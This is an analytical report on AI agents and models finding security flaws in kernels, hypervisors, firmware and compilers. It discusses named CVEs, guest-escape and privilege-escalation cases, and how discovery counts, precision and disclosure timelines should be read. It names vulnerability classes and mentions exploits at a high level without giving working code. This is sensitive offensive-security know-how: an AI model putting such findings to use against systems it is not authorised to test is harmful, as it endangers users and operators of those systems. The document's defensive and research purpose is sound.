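# AI agents as finders of vulnerabilities in kernels, hypervisors, firmware and compilers

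## Low-level software, its flaws and how a finding is proved

Low-level software is what all other programs run on. It includes the kernel at the core of an operating system, the hypervisors that let one computer run several virtual ones, and the firmware stored inside devices. Compilers are grouped with them because they turn the source code of all this software into working programs. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule of the system, for instance by reading another user's files or taking control of the machine.

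For decades a fairly small number of specialists looked for such flaws, using tools that each caught some kinds and missed others. AI agents now do some of this work. An agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task using tools, for example to read code and run programs. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 50,000 sources, concludes that by October 2025 agents could find, prove and fix vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. But "find" can mean anything from having a hunch about a line of code to identifying a flaw that a maintainer (a developer responsible for the code) has accepted and repaired.

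### Kernels, hypervisors, firmware and compilers

The kernel controls memory, devices and permissions for all other programs. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes the protections users may expect. An ordinary user can keep other ordinary users out of their files, memory and running programs, and nobody without special privileges can alter the kernel's state or bring the machine down. Local privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access to the machine gains administrator rights, clearly violates these protections. An administrator who uses administrator rights does not violate them, and bugs that require physical access to the machine or a maliciously prepared disk image generally count as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

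The processor helps enforce these rules by running code in several modes with different privileges. Applications run in the least privileged mode and must go through the kernel to do anything that could affect other programs. On many Arm chips, applications run at level 0, kernels at level 1, hypervisors at level 2 and a small piece of firmware at level 3. Code at level 3 determines whether the other levels run in a secure state, with access to protected memory, or in an ordinary state, according to Arm's developer documentation.

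A hypervisor runs several virtual machines, called guests, on one computer, called the host, and keeps them apart. Each guest has its own kernel. Some hypervisors, such as Xen, run directly on the hardware. Others, such as VirtualBox, run as a program on the host's operating system, so a flaw in the host's kernel undermines them too. Cloud companies put different customers' guests on the same host. *From Hypervisor to Container*, a 2026 survey of cloud security, ranks an escape from a guest as the most severe threat in that setting, since one escape can spread to every other guest on the machine. Containers are a lighter alternative in which applications share a single kernel, but their isolation is weaker. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) traces the many known container escapes to that shared kernel.

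Firmware is software stored in a device to start or control its hardware. In a PC or server, the main firmware runs first and then loads the operating system. It sits in a flash chip on the motherboard. *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring firmware, describes how an attacker who compromises this firmware can therefore keep control even after the owner reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disk. Repairs are also slow to arrive, and the US standards agency NIST warns that a device's firmware may rarely or never be updated in its lifetime.

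Manufacturers protect the start-up process with a root of trust, a small chip or piece of firmware that checks everything a machine loads afterwards. It verifies the digital signature of the first firmware component, and further checks follow in sequence up to the kernel, as Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* outlines. No earlier check can catch a flaw in the root of trust itself.

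The compiler is not part of this order of privileges, and many machines that depend on it do not have it installed. It passes its errors on through the programs it produces, so a kernel can be vulnerable even if a reviewer has read its source code and rightly found it correct.

A flaw in a lower layer defeats the protections above it because those protections consist of data and code that the lower layer controls. For example, the kernel keeps a record that a file is private and checks it when a program tries to open the file, but anyone who can write to the kernel's memory can change the record or skip the check. Similarly, an attacker who controls a hypervisor can alter the memory of a guest's kernel even if that kernel has no flaws, and compromised firmware can load an altered kernel. Engineers call the components that everything else relies on in this way the trusted computing base. The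 damage from a flaw in a higher layer is more contained. A flaw in a web browser gives an attacker at most the browser's own rights, and going further takes a second flaw, often one in the kernel.

### Recurring kinds of flaw

A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold, overwriting whatever is next to it. A use-after-free occurs when a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it, even though the block may now hold something else. Both are common in C, the language most kernels are written in, because C leaves programmers to keep track of memory themselves.

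A race condition is an error whose outcome depends on the timing of two activities that access the same data. A missing check means that code carries out a request without first verifying that the requester is allowed to make it, or that a value is within the permitted range. Miscompilation occurs when a bug in the compiler produces a program that behaves differently from what its source code specifies.

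These flaws leave different traces. Memory errors often crash the program or set off a memory checker. A missing permission check usually does neither, because the system carries out the request and reports success. A race may cause a visible error only once in a million runs, and a miscompiled program can work normally for years. Search methods differ largely in which of these traces they can detect.

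### How people looked for flaws before agents

The oldest way to find vulnerabilities is to read the code. An expert who understands what a function is for can notice that a check is missing. This is hard to do for a system as large as Linux, which has tens of millions of lines. Sustained auditing does seem to help. Lbath and colleagues cite research that found a decline in vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after years of audits. But the audits did not catch every bug. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, which developers have since fixed.

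Static analysers examine code without running it and flag whatever matches a rule. They can cover a whole codebase with little effort, but they often cannot determine whether the situation they flag could ever arise, so people have to sort real problems from false alarms. They also miss any kind of mistake that nobody has written a rule for.

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for failures. Its reports are more reliable than an analyser's because the failures it records did happen. It misses flaws that cause no visible failure and code that its inputs never reach. Its reports also tend to lack an explanation, which can delay fixes. Of 8,387 reports from syzbot, an automated service that fuzzes the Linux kernel, developers fixed 26% within 90 days between 2019 and 2023, according to figures collected by Lbath and colleagues.

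Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. A successful proof covers every case the specification describes, which testing cannot do. But it does not cover anything the specification leaves out, and it usually assumes that the hardware works correctly, and sometimes that the compiler does too. Lbath and colleagues note that verified systems have failed mostly where they meet unverified code. The work required has also limited formal verification to fairly small pieces of software.

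### What an agent adds

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers and describes security analysis as a loop in which the analyst inspects the evidence, forms a hypothesis, runs a tool, interprets the output and revises the plan. A language model on its own gives one response to one prompt, but an agent can repeat the loop many times. It might suspect that a driver never checks a length against the space available, search the rest of the code for an earlier check, and drop the idea if it finds one. Otherwise, it can write a test, run it on an isolated copy of the system and observe the result.

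Agents can use analysers and fuzzers, so these older tools are not obsolete. Thomas Ptacek, a veteran vulnerability researcher quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability*, called agents "a superset of both fuzzing and static analysis", though he acknowledged that this was reductive. His description seems right about the kinds of work an agent can do, but less so about coverage. An analyser applies its rules to every function it is given, whereas an agent reads selectively and may never open the file that contains the flaw. An agent can also argue plausibly for a flaw that does not exist, so its hypotheses need to be tested. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, observed in the same discussion that a second automated pass often removes false alarms before any person sees them.

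### From suspicion to deployed fix

A finding can stop at any of six rungs, and each one leaves a question open.

| Rung | What someone has established | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | Some code looks wrong | Whether anything can actually go wrong |
| Reproduced flaw | A test makes the failure happen | Whether the failure breaks a security rule |
| Flaw shown to be exploitable | An attacker could gain something forbidden | Whether the maintainer agrees |
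| Flaw confirmed by the maintainer | The people responsible for the code accept the report | When a fix will come, and whether it will work |
| Merged fix | The project's main code contains a correction | Whether the correction is complete and has reached released versions |
| Deployed fix | Machines in use run the corrected version | How many machines still do not |

Confirming a suspected flaw requires a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. Linux developers insist on a way to reproduce the problem because, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* puts it, "if an issue cannot be reproduced, it is not exploitable". This is a sensible rule for sorting reports, but it is too strong as a general claim, since a more patient person may reproduce a race that someone else could not. Checking also takes time. When Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described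 his work with an agent on the Linux kernel, he had five confirmed vulnerabilities and several hundred crashes he had not yet checked, and InfoQ reports that he was withholding the unchecked ones from the maintainers.

A reproducible crash is not always a vulnerability. Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer, wrote in a May 2026 change to the project's guidance that most bugs sent to the security team were regular bugs that reporters had mislabelled (Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*). It is also easy to mistake a vulnerability for a regular bug. The team that catalogues Linux vulnerabilities holds that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this is often not evident when developers fix it. A working exploit proves that a bug is a vulnerability, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't. Maintainers therefore often fix a reproduced bug without waiting for an exploit,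 and for some findings nobody ever writes one.

A fix drafted by an AI model may not be good enough to merge. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models write fixes for six known vulnerabilities. Few attempts closed every known way to exploit the flaw without introducing errors in the program's behaviour, though the sample was small and the cases were complex. Lbath and colleagues report that an OpenAI repair programme had to roll back only 0.53% of its fixes. That figure may leave out incomplete fixes, because a fix is normally rolled back when it breaks something, and an incomplete fix may break nothing. People also write incomplete fixes. In one older study that the survey cites, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully.

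A fix can take a long time to reach users after it is merged. Roi Nisimi, a guest of Bressers (2026) in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, searches for fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version. In companies, a software fix can take more than six months to reach 90% of employees' machines, according to research cited by Lbath and colleagues.

Counts of findings taken at different stages differ enormously, even within one project. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw AI findings yielded 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The security company VulnCheck followed the findings of Anthropic's Project Glasswing for seven months. By its count, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, made 7,349 of them public and marked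 217 as fixed (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, reports 948 local privilege escalation flaws. That is more than four times Anthropic's 217, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was more productive, because the two figures count different things. The 948 are flaws that OpenAI's own system validated and drafted fixes for, while the 217 are findings that Anthropic's public list showed as repaired.

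Even counts meant to measure the same level of proof can disagree. Also in November 2026, Lbath and colleagues used Anthropic's dashboard to count 464 fixes among 1,871 reports that an outside firm had reviewed first, and 165 among 3,216 that went directly to maintainers. The total of 629 is nearly three times VulnCheck's figure, probably because the two counts draw on different lists.

### Precision and recall

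Precision is the share of reported vulnerabilities that prove to be real. Recall is the share of existing vulnerabilities that the search finds. If a driver contains 20 vulnerabilities and an agent reports 10, of which 8 are real, its precision is 80% (8 of 10) and its recall is 40% (8 of 20). A more cautious agent that reported only two vulnerabilities, both real, would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 10%.

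Recall was easy to calculate in the example because the total of 20 vulnerabilities was given. In real software, the total is unknown. The first agent's ten reports would look the same whether the driver held 8 vulnerabilities, all of which it found, or 800, of which it found 1%. Lbath and colleagues therefore rate systems by precision, since people can check every result a system delivers but don't know what flaws it missed.

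Researchers can measure an agent's recall, the share of flaws it finds, by planting flaws in a program or by testing the agent on an old version whose flaws have since come to light. This gives a true recall figure, but only for flaws that somebody already knew how to make or find. Researchers could also borrow a method from ecology and estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches. This method requires the searches to be independent. If similar models tend to notice the same flaws, the overlap will be too large, making the estimated total too low and the estimated recall too high.

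A precision figure means little unless readers know who judged the findings and by what rule. According to Lbath and colleagues, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings from Claude Mythos Preview that they assessed. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, declined to accept 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner as vulnerabilities. Results from one small project do not refute the 90.6% figure, and that scanner leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

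### CVE records and coordinated disclosure

A CVE record is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, with a number that everyone can use to refer to the same flaw. Anyone who looks for the effects of AI in the catalogue has to allow for the different rules followed by the organisations that issue the numbers. The Linux team explains in the kernel documentation's *CVEs* that it is "overly cautious" and gives a number to any bug fix it identifies as a possible security issue, normally only once a fix has reached a stable version of the kernel. A count of Linux records therefore leaves out most unfixed flaws and is close to a count of merged fixes, many of them for bugs that nobody has shown to be exploitable.

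Coordinated disclosure is the practice of telling the maintainer about a flaw first and publishing it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. The delay gives the maintainer time to prepare a fix, and the deadline discourages neglect. This works only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. That used to be a reasonable assumption. By one estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities in a year. Linux developers have never allowed much delay. Once a fix is ready, they will hold it back for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

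AI agents have weakened the assumption that a newly found flaw can be kept secret until it is fixed. Tarreau's 2026 guidance is to treat any kernel bug found with AI assistance as public, because several researchers keep finding the same bugs at once, often on the same day. Only the means of reproducing the bug should stay private. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". Outside the kernel, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in October 2026, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended, according to Lbath and colleagues. Rediscovery also distorts tallies of flaws found, since two laboratories that find the same flaw can each count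 it.

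## Single flaws credited to AI in kernels and hypervisors

A single flaw is easier to assess than a tally of findings, because anyone can read the advisory and see whether the maintainers fixed it. Since 2025, researchers have credited AI models with finding several serious flaws in kernels and hypervisors, some of which had gone unnoticed for more than 15 years. The model's share of the work varies widely between cases, and few finders counted their failed attempts.

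### o3 and the Linux file server

In 2025, Sean Heelan, a vulnerability researcher, was auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files with other computers over the SMB protocol. Ksmbd answers requests from the network, so remote attackers may be able to exploit a flaw in it. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* recounts how he found a use-after-free in ksmbd's login code by hand (CVE-2025-37778) and then used that flaw to test OpenAI's o3 model.

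Heelan gave o3 a short description of ksmbd and about 3,300 lines of code, including everything needed to recognise the flaw. He told it which kind of flaw to look for and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, found nothing wrong 66 times and raised 28 false alarms. These figures add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly wrong. As given, they mean that 8 of 36 reports were correct, a precision of about 22%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan saw a two- to threefold improvement from Sonnet 3.7 to o3, though a gap of 8 to 3 is small enough to be chance.

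A model with a hit rate of only 8% has a better chance of finding the flaw if it is run repeatedly. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 8%, nine runs give slightly better than even odds. They would also produce two or three false alarms, and someone who knows the code would have to read every report to tell which was right.

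Heelan then made the task harder by supplying the code for all of ksmbd's commands at once, about 12,000 lines. The hit rate for the known flaw fell to 1 in 100, at which rate a 50% chance of finding it takes 69 runs. But he noticed that one of the other reports described a flaw that was new to him, another use-after-free, this time in the code that logs users off. Recognising it required reasoning about several simultaneous connections. Linux developers have fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-37899. Heelan estimated the signal-to-noise ratio in this test at about 1 to 50.

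The new report also made him realise that the fix he had proposed for the login flaw was inadequate. He reread o3's earlier reports and found that some contained the same mistake while others avoided it. In theory, then, he would have written a better fix with o3's help, but he was less sure that he would have in practice, because with so many false alarms he might not have read each report closely enough to notice the better fix.

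o3 was not working as an agent here. It had no tools, so it could not open another file or run a test. Heelan had chosen the component, the kind of flaw and the code to examine, and he knew ksmbd well enough to pick out the one report that mattered. He describes no working exploit for the new flaw.

### Claude on Linux, FreeBSD and OpenBSD

By early 2026, researchers were leaving much more of the search to the model. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) reports that a short script directed the agent to one source file after another, and that Carlini gave it little other guidance.

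The best-known result is a buffer overflow in the kernel's NFS server, which, like ksmbd, shares files over a network. A remote attacker could use it to overwrite kernel memory. Carlini chose this flaw for a conference talk because finding it took a detailed understanding of the NFS protocol, which suggests that the agent did more than match familiar patterns. The change that introduced the flaw dates from September 2003, which makes it about 22 and a half years old, rather than the 23 that Lynch gives.

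Lynch searched for other Linux flaws that Carlini had fixed or reported and found four, each with a patch. One, in the io_uring interface for fast input and output, let the kernel read past the end of a block of memory. Another was a missing check in the code for futexes, which programs use to coordinate their threads. The other two were a use-after-free and an error in handling signed numbers, both in ksmbd. Heelan had already searched ksmbd by hand and with o3, so a component can still yield flaws after a careful search.

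Carlini told his audience, "I have never found one of these in my life before," referring to remotely exploitable overflows in Linux, but he had found several with the model. His own work was mostly checking the crashes the agent found, and it found them faster than he could check them, which left him with a backlog.

He also tried to reproduce his results with two models that were six and eight months old, and they found only a small fraction of the flaws. This is evidence of rapid progress, but the comparison favours the newer model because it counted only flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, leaving out any that the older models might have caught and Opus 4.6 missed. Heelan's test avoided this bias because he had found his benchmark flaw himself before running any model.

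A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, needed even less help. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the NFS server of FreeBSD, another open-source operating system (CVE-2026-4747). The flaw lets anyone who can reach the server over the internet take complete control of it. They report that the model searched hundreds of files over several hours, found the flaw and produced a working exploit, with no human involvement after the initial request. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

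The exploit demonstrated the flaw and also helped show how serious it was. A standard defence against overflows did not cover that piece of code, but a reviewer reading only the source code might have concluded that the defence made this overflow harmless. Few of the other cases have evidence this strong, since most finders stopped once they had shown that the flaw existed.

Mythos Preview also found the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD's TCP code. The bug would have let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers TCP connections. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues could not know in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings, so neither figure is quite the cost of finding this one flaw.

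### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a logic error in the Linux kernel's cryptographic code that lets any ordinary user gain administrator rights and also allows escape from a container. It dates from 2017 and affected essentially every mainstream Linux distribution. The security company Theori found it with the help of Xint Code, its AI-based code scanner, and described it on a dedicated website, *Copy Fail* (2026).

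Taeyang Lee of Theori reported the flaw to the Linux security team on 23 March 2026, and developers merged a fix on 1 April, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*. Theori disclosed the flaw on 29 April and published a working exploit. Some major distributions had still not shipped the fix, although it had been in the main kernel for four weeks, so their users were exposed to a public exploit.

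Accounts differ on who found *Copy Fail*. Theori credits Xint Code, and says the scan took about an hour and was started by a single instruction. Tenable credits the scanner with only part of the discovery. Infosecurity Magazine's headline credits a researcher equipped with AI, meaning Lee. In a fuller explanation, Theori says that Lee's own research came first. He suspected that a particular interaction between parts of the kernel might hide a neglected kind of flaw, and the scanner then searched for such flaws across the whole cryptographic subsystem.

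This is a good use of an AI scanner, since a person would need far longer than an hour to read all that code. But the hour does not include the research Lee used to decide where to look, or the work of confirming the result. Theori sells Xint Code, so it has a reason to emphasise the scanner's part. The company reports that the same scan found other high-severity flaws, which it was still keeping confidential, but it does not say how many false alarms there were.

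### A race condition in Xen

The clearest hypervisor case is CVE-2026-23558, a race condition in Xen made public in April 2026. Xen Project's advisory XSA-486, *grant table v2 race in status page mapping*, concerns grant tables, which guests use to share memory with one another. The developers had repaired this code twice before, and both rounds of repairs left a gap. Every version since 4.0, released in 2010, was vulnerable. The project released patches with the advisory.

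The Xen Project credits the discovery to Claude Opus 4.6 and the diagnosis "as a security issue" to Rafal Wojtczuk. Few credit lines distinguish these two steps on the way from suspicion to fix. The wording is ambiguous, since the model may have described an ordinary bug without seeing its significance, or it may have suggested a vulnerability that Wojtczuk then had to confirm. The advisory gives no details of how he used the model, how long he spent or how many other suspected bugs he rejected.

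The consequences are also less certain than the severity score suggests. The project says only that a guest gaining higher privileges, leaking information or bringing down the whole host "cannot be excluded". The public record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-23558* (2026), includes a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and an entry from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation as of 19 May 2026. Maintainers confirmed and fixed the flaw, but nobody has publicly shown that an attacker could use it to escape from a guest.

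The April flaw arose when a guest switched from version 2 of the grant tables back to version 1. In July 2026 the Xen Project fixed two more races, one involving the same switch and one involving the opposite switch, and credited Mark Esler with finding them. Both had also been present since Xen 4.0. The earlier search had caught one flaw that human developers had missed twice, but closely related ones remained in the code for another three months.

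A missing AI credit is also weak evidence that a finder worked without AI. The five July advisories numbered XSA-497 to XSA-501, which the French security team CERT-Renater reproduced in *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN798* (2026), credit only people or companies. Some of these finders may have used a model without mentioning it.

### VirtualBox, QEMU and an unnamed hypervisor

In *Escaping the Guest* (Tokarev, 2025), the data security company Cyera describes using Claude to find a flaw in VirtualBox that turned out to be known already. The company's account is more candid than most about what went wrong.

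Tokarev's team ran a static analyser over VirtualBox's graphics code and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to sort through the results, which comprised thousands of warnings and more than four million characters. After hundreds of warnings, they had found no serious flaw. Each warning came with too little of the surrounding code, so the model often reported that a check was missing when it was elsewhere. The team then had the model trace the code itself, using a detailed procedure and examples of the kinds of flaw they wanted to find. Tokarev writes of fine-tuning, which usually means training a model further, but the team changed only the model's instructions.

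The first major lead was a convincing false alarm. The model reported a use-after-free that would occur if two operations ran at the same time, but the researchers could not reproduce it. After they supplied more documentation, the model found that code in a different file makes VirtualBox run these operations one at a time. Each function looked unsafe on its own, and ruling out the race required understanding the whole program.

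The second lead was a real flaw, an integer overflow, which occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it. The flaw could let a guest read and overwrite memory on the host, and the team reports using it to crash the hypervisor. Oracle, which makes VirtualBox, confirmed the flaw but said the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors, had submitted it first (CVE-2025-53024).

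The earlier finders were probably a team of young Korean researchers. Han-seo Kim's 2025 talk *Korean Rookie Hackers' Journey* describes their winning entry at the hacking contest Pwn2Own, which used an integer overflow in what appears to be the same VirtualBox function. If so, Cyera's model found a flaw good enough to win a major contest, assuming that no hint of the earlier report had reached the model or the team. The case isn't evidence that the model finds flaws that people miss. People also did a lot of the work, including choosing the component, writing the procedure and exposing the false alarm.

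*QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026) describes another collaboration, between the security company Calif and Claude. QEMU emulates a computer's hardware for virtual machines, and UTM, a program for Apple devices, included a copy of QEMU that was older than the current version. Calif asked Claude to look both for flaws that QEMU had already fixed and for new ones, and reports that after a handful of further instructions the model found a way for a guest to run code on the host. The two searches call for different skills, since a model can compare the outdated copy with the corrected version only when looking for old flaws.

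Carlini and colleagues report another guest-to-host flaw in a hypervisor they did not name, because its developers had not fixed the flaw by April 2026. The hypervisor is written in a memory-safe language, which is designed to prevent errors such as buffer overflows. Any hypervisor needs some code that bypasses these protections to control hardware, and the flaw was in such code. A malicious guest could use it to corrupt the host's memory and easily crash the host, but Mythos Preview could not turn it into a full escape.

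The company published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report on the flaw so that such claims can be checked later. Any change to a document changes its fingerprint, so when the report comes out, readers can confirm that it existed in April and that nobody has altered it since. The fingerprint is not evidence that the report is correct, which readers can check only with the report itself or a confirmation from the hypervisor's developers.

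### Januscape as a comparison

In July 2026, Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel (CVE-2026-53359; Kim, *Januscape*, 2026). The flaw is a use-after-free in the code that manages guests' memory. It had been there for about 16 years and lets a guest escape to the host on both Intel and AMD machines. Kim had already used it successfully in kvmCTF, a Google programme that rewards people for breaking out of a KVM guest. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to the headline of Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Linux developers fixed the flaw in June, according to *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems* (Underhill, 2026).

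Kim does not mention AI in this announcement or in *Zapscape*, his page on a later KVM escape (CVE-2026-64561). That escape has a different cause, which had been in the kernel since 2020. He presents the two as part of a trilogy of KVM escapes and expects more such flaws to appear. It is unclear whether a model helped him find any of these escapes.

Januscape is about as old as the Xen flaw, and there is much stronger evidence that an attacker could use it. If Kim worked without AI, one person was still finding flaws in 2026 that match or surpass the best hypervisor flaws credited to models. If he used AI, any list compiled from credit lines omits one of the year's most valuable discoveries. Either way, a flaw's age and severity are poor clues to whether a model found it.

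### How much a credited flaw proves

Official advisories and fixes are good evidence that these flaws were real, because maintainers would be unlikely to change their code to fix flaws that did not exist. The cases show that models can find previously unknown flaws in kernels and hypervisors that experts have reviewed for years. Some of these flaws are of kinds that older tools handle badly, such as the logic error in Copy Fail.

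Maintainers can check a flaw, but they usually cannot check who or what found it. They rely on the finder's account, and the finder may work for the company that sells the model or the scanner. "Found by AI" also covers very different divisions of labour between people and AI, as the best documented cases show.

| Flaw | Kind and age | AI system | What people did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux ksmbd, CVE-2025-37899 | Use-after-free, age not given | o3, without tools | Chose the component, code and kind of flaw; picked out the correct report | Fixed |
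| Linux NFS server | Buffer overflow, about 23 years | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent | Set up the search and checked the result | Fixed |
| FreeBSD NFS server, CVE-2026-4747 | Buffer overflow, 17 years | Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | Made the initial request | Public, with a working exploit |
| Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431 | Logic error, 9 years | Xint Code | Supplied the idea that guided the scan | Fixed in April 2026 |
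| Xen, CVE-2026-23558 | Race condition, in all versions since 2010 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Recognised it as a security issue | Fixed in April 2026 |
| VirtualBox, CVE-2025-53024 | Integer overflow, age not given | Claude with a detailed procedure | Chose the component, wrote the procedure, exposed a false alarm | Confirmed, but already reported by others |
| Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 | Use-after-free, about 16 years | None mentioned | Found and exploited it | Fixed in June 2026 |

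People probably did somewhat less of the work in the later cases in the table, since Heelan had to select the code for o3 in 2025 and Mythos Preview searched hundreds of files without help in 2026. But the people in these cases also had different aims and skills, and they described their own work in different amounts of detail. "Made the initial request" is Anthropic's description of its own product, and it covers only the discovery and the exploit. Someone still had to build the system that ran the agent, check the result and report it to FreeBSD.

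Selection is a bigger problem, because people publish the searches that succeed. A model that succeeds in only 1% of runs has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 runs, so a single published discovery is compatible with almost any hit rate. If Heelan had published only the report that led to CVE-2025-37899, readers would have seen a subtle flaw correctly explained and none of the false alarms. He and Carlini's team are unusual in giving the number of runs behind a discovery, and only Heelan also counted the false alarms.

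Headlines tend to feature a flaw's age, but age alone doesn't show how hard the flaw was to find. A flaw can go unreported for 23 years because it is hard to see or because few people looked closely. Carlini and colleagues call the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward and attribute much of the model's success to scale. Agents can search nearly every important file, including those a human reviewer would skip on the assumption that someone must have checked them already.

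The most useful missing figure is the amount of human work per confirmed flaw, which a credit line does not show. The model would have saved Wojtczuk a great deal of reading if he had looked at three suspected bugs before recognising the one in Xen, but if he had looked at three hundred, he might have done better to read the code himself.

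## Laboratory scans of whole operating system kernels

When a laboratory scans a kernel and publishes the totals, readers can see how much code the agents examined, how many suspected vulnerabilities turned out not to be real and what the search cost, none of which they can learn from a single credited discovery. The best documented scan is the one OpenAI ran on Linux in October 2026. Anthropic had searched OpenBSD and FreeBSD that spring.

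### OpenAI's October 2026 scan of Linux

OpenAI describes a five-stage system of agents it built to look for flaws. Scout agents choose which code to examine, and analyst agents study it and report suspected flaws. The system then tries to reproduce each flaw, checks whether an attacker could exploit it, and drafts a patch.

The scouts considered the whole Linux kernel, which has more than 40 million lines of code, and looked for code that matters for security and that an ordinary user can reach. They picked 5,034 targets containing about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel, according to *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web. The closer analysis covered only these targets, so calling it a scan of the whole kernel somewhat overstates its coverage.

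The run took about 30 hours, and the model use cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's API rates for customers, according to *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες* (Amprazis, 2026). The scouts accounted for $3,426 of that, or 0.3%.

OpenAI's summary gives a final count of 948 local privilege escalation flaws and a rounded cost of $1.2 million. The intermediate counts below come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). The percentages and unit costs are calculated from these counts and the exact total cost.

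| Stage reached | Count | Share of the previous count | Total cost divided by the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 | | $526 |
| Reproduced flaws | 1,724 | 75% | $704 |
| Working exploits that gain administrator rights | 1,169 | 68% | $1,038 |
| Distinct local privilege escalation flaws | 948 | 81% | $1,280 |

Overall, 41% of the suspected flaws proved to be distinct and exploitable, but this figure is hard to interpret because it combines three different kinds of step.

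The first step tests whether the suspected flaws are real. The agents failed to reproduce 584 of the 2,308. Some of these were surely false alarms, but others may have been real flaws that are hard to trigger, such as race conditions. If the reproductions are sound, at least about 75% of the suspected flaws were real. In Heelan's 2025 test of o3 on Linux's file-sharing code, the figure was about 22%. The two tests used different code and different rules for what counted as correct, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much models have improved.

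The second step is to determine what an attacker could gain. A reproduced flaw may leak information or merely crash the machine. Radar Digital reports 291 demonstrations of information leaks in addition to the 1,169 exploits. If no flaw appears in both groups, the agents demonstrated neither a leak nor an exploit for the remaining 264 reproduced flaws, or 15%. These may be ordinary bugs, or vulnerabilities that the agents failed to exploit.

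In the last step, OpenAI merged exploits that relied on the same flaw, which it identified by comparing the variants and the fixes they required. The earlier counts probably contain duplicates too. If duplicates were as common among the 1,724 reproduced flaws as among the exploits, there would be about 1,400 distinct reproduced flaws, and 948 would be 68% of them. Dividing 948 by 1,724 gives only 55%, which probably understates the agents' success at exploitation.

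### Where the accounts disagree

Press accounts agree on 948 privilege escalation flaws but differ on the number of information leaks. Radar Digital gives 291, as does the Russian site OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). The Czech writer Fikar gives 219 in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*. One number may be a slip, since they differ only in the order of the last two digits, but both could be right. Another Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), lists the 291 as demonstrations. Removing duplicates would reduce them, as it reduced 1,169 exploits to 948 flaws, and a fall from 291 to 219 would be in about the same proportion.

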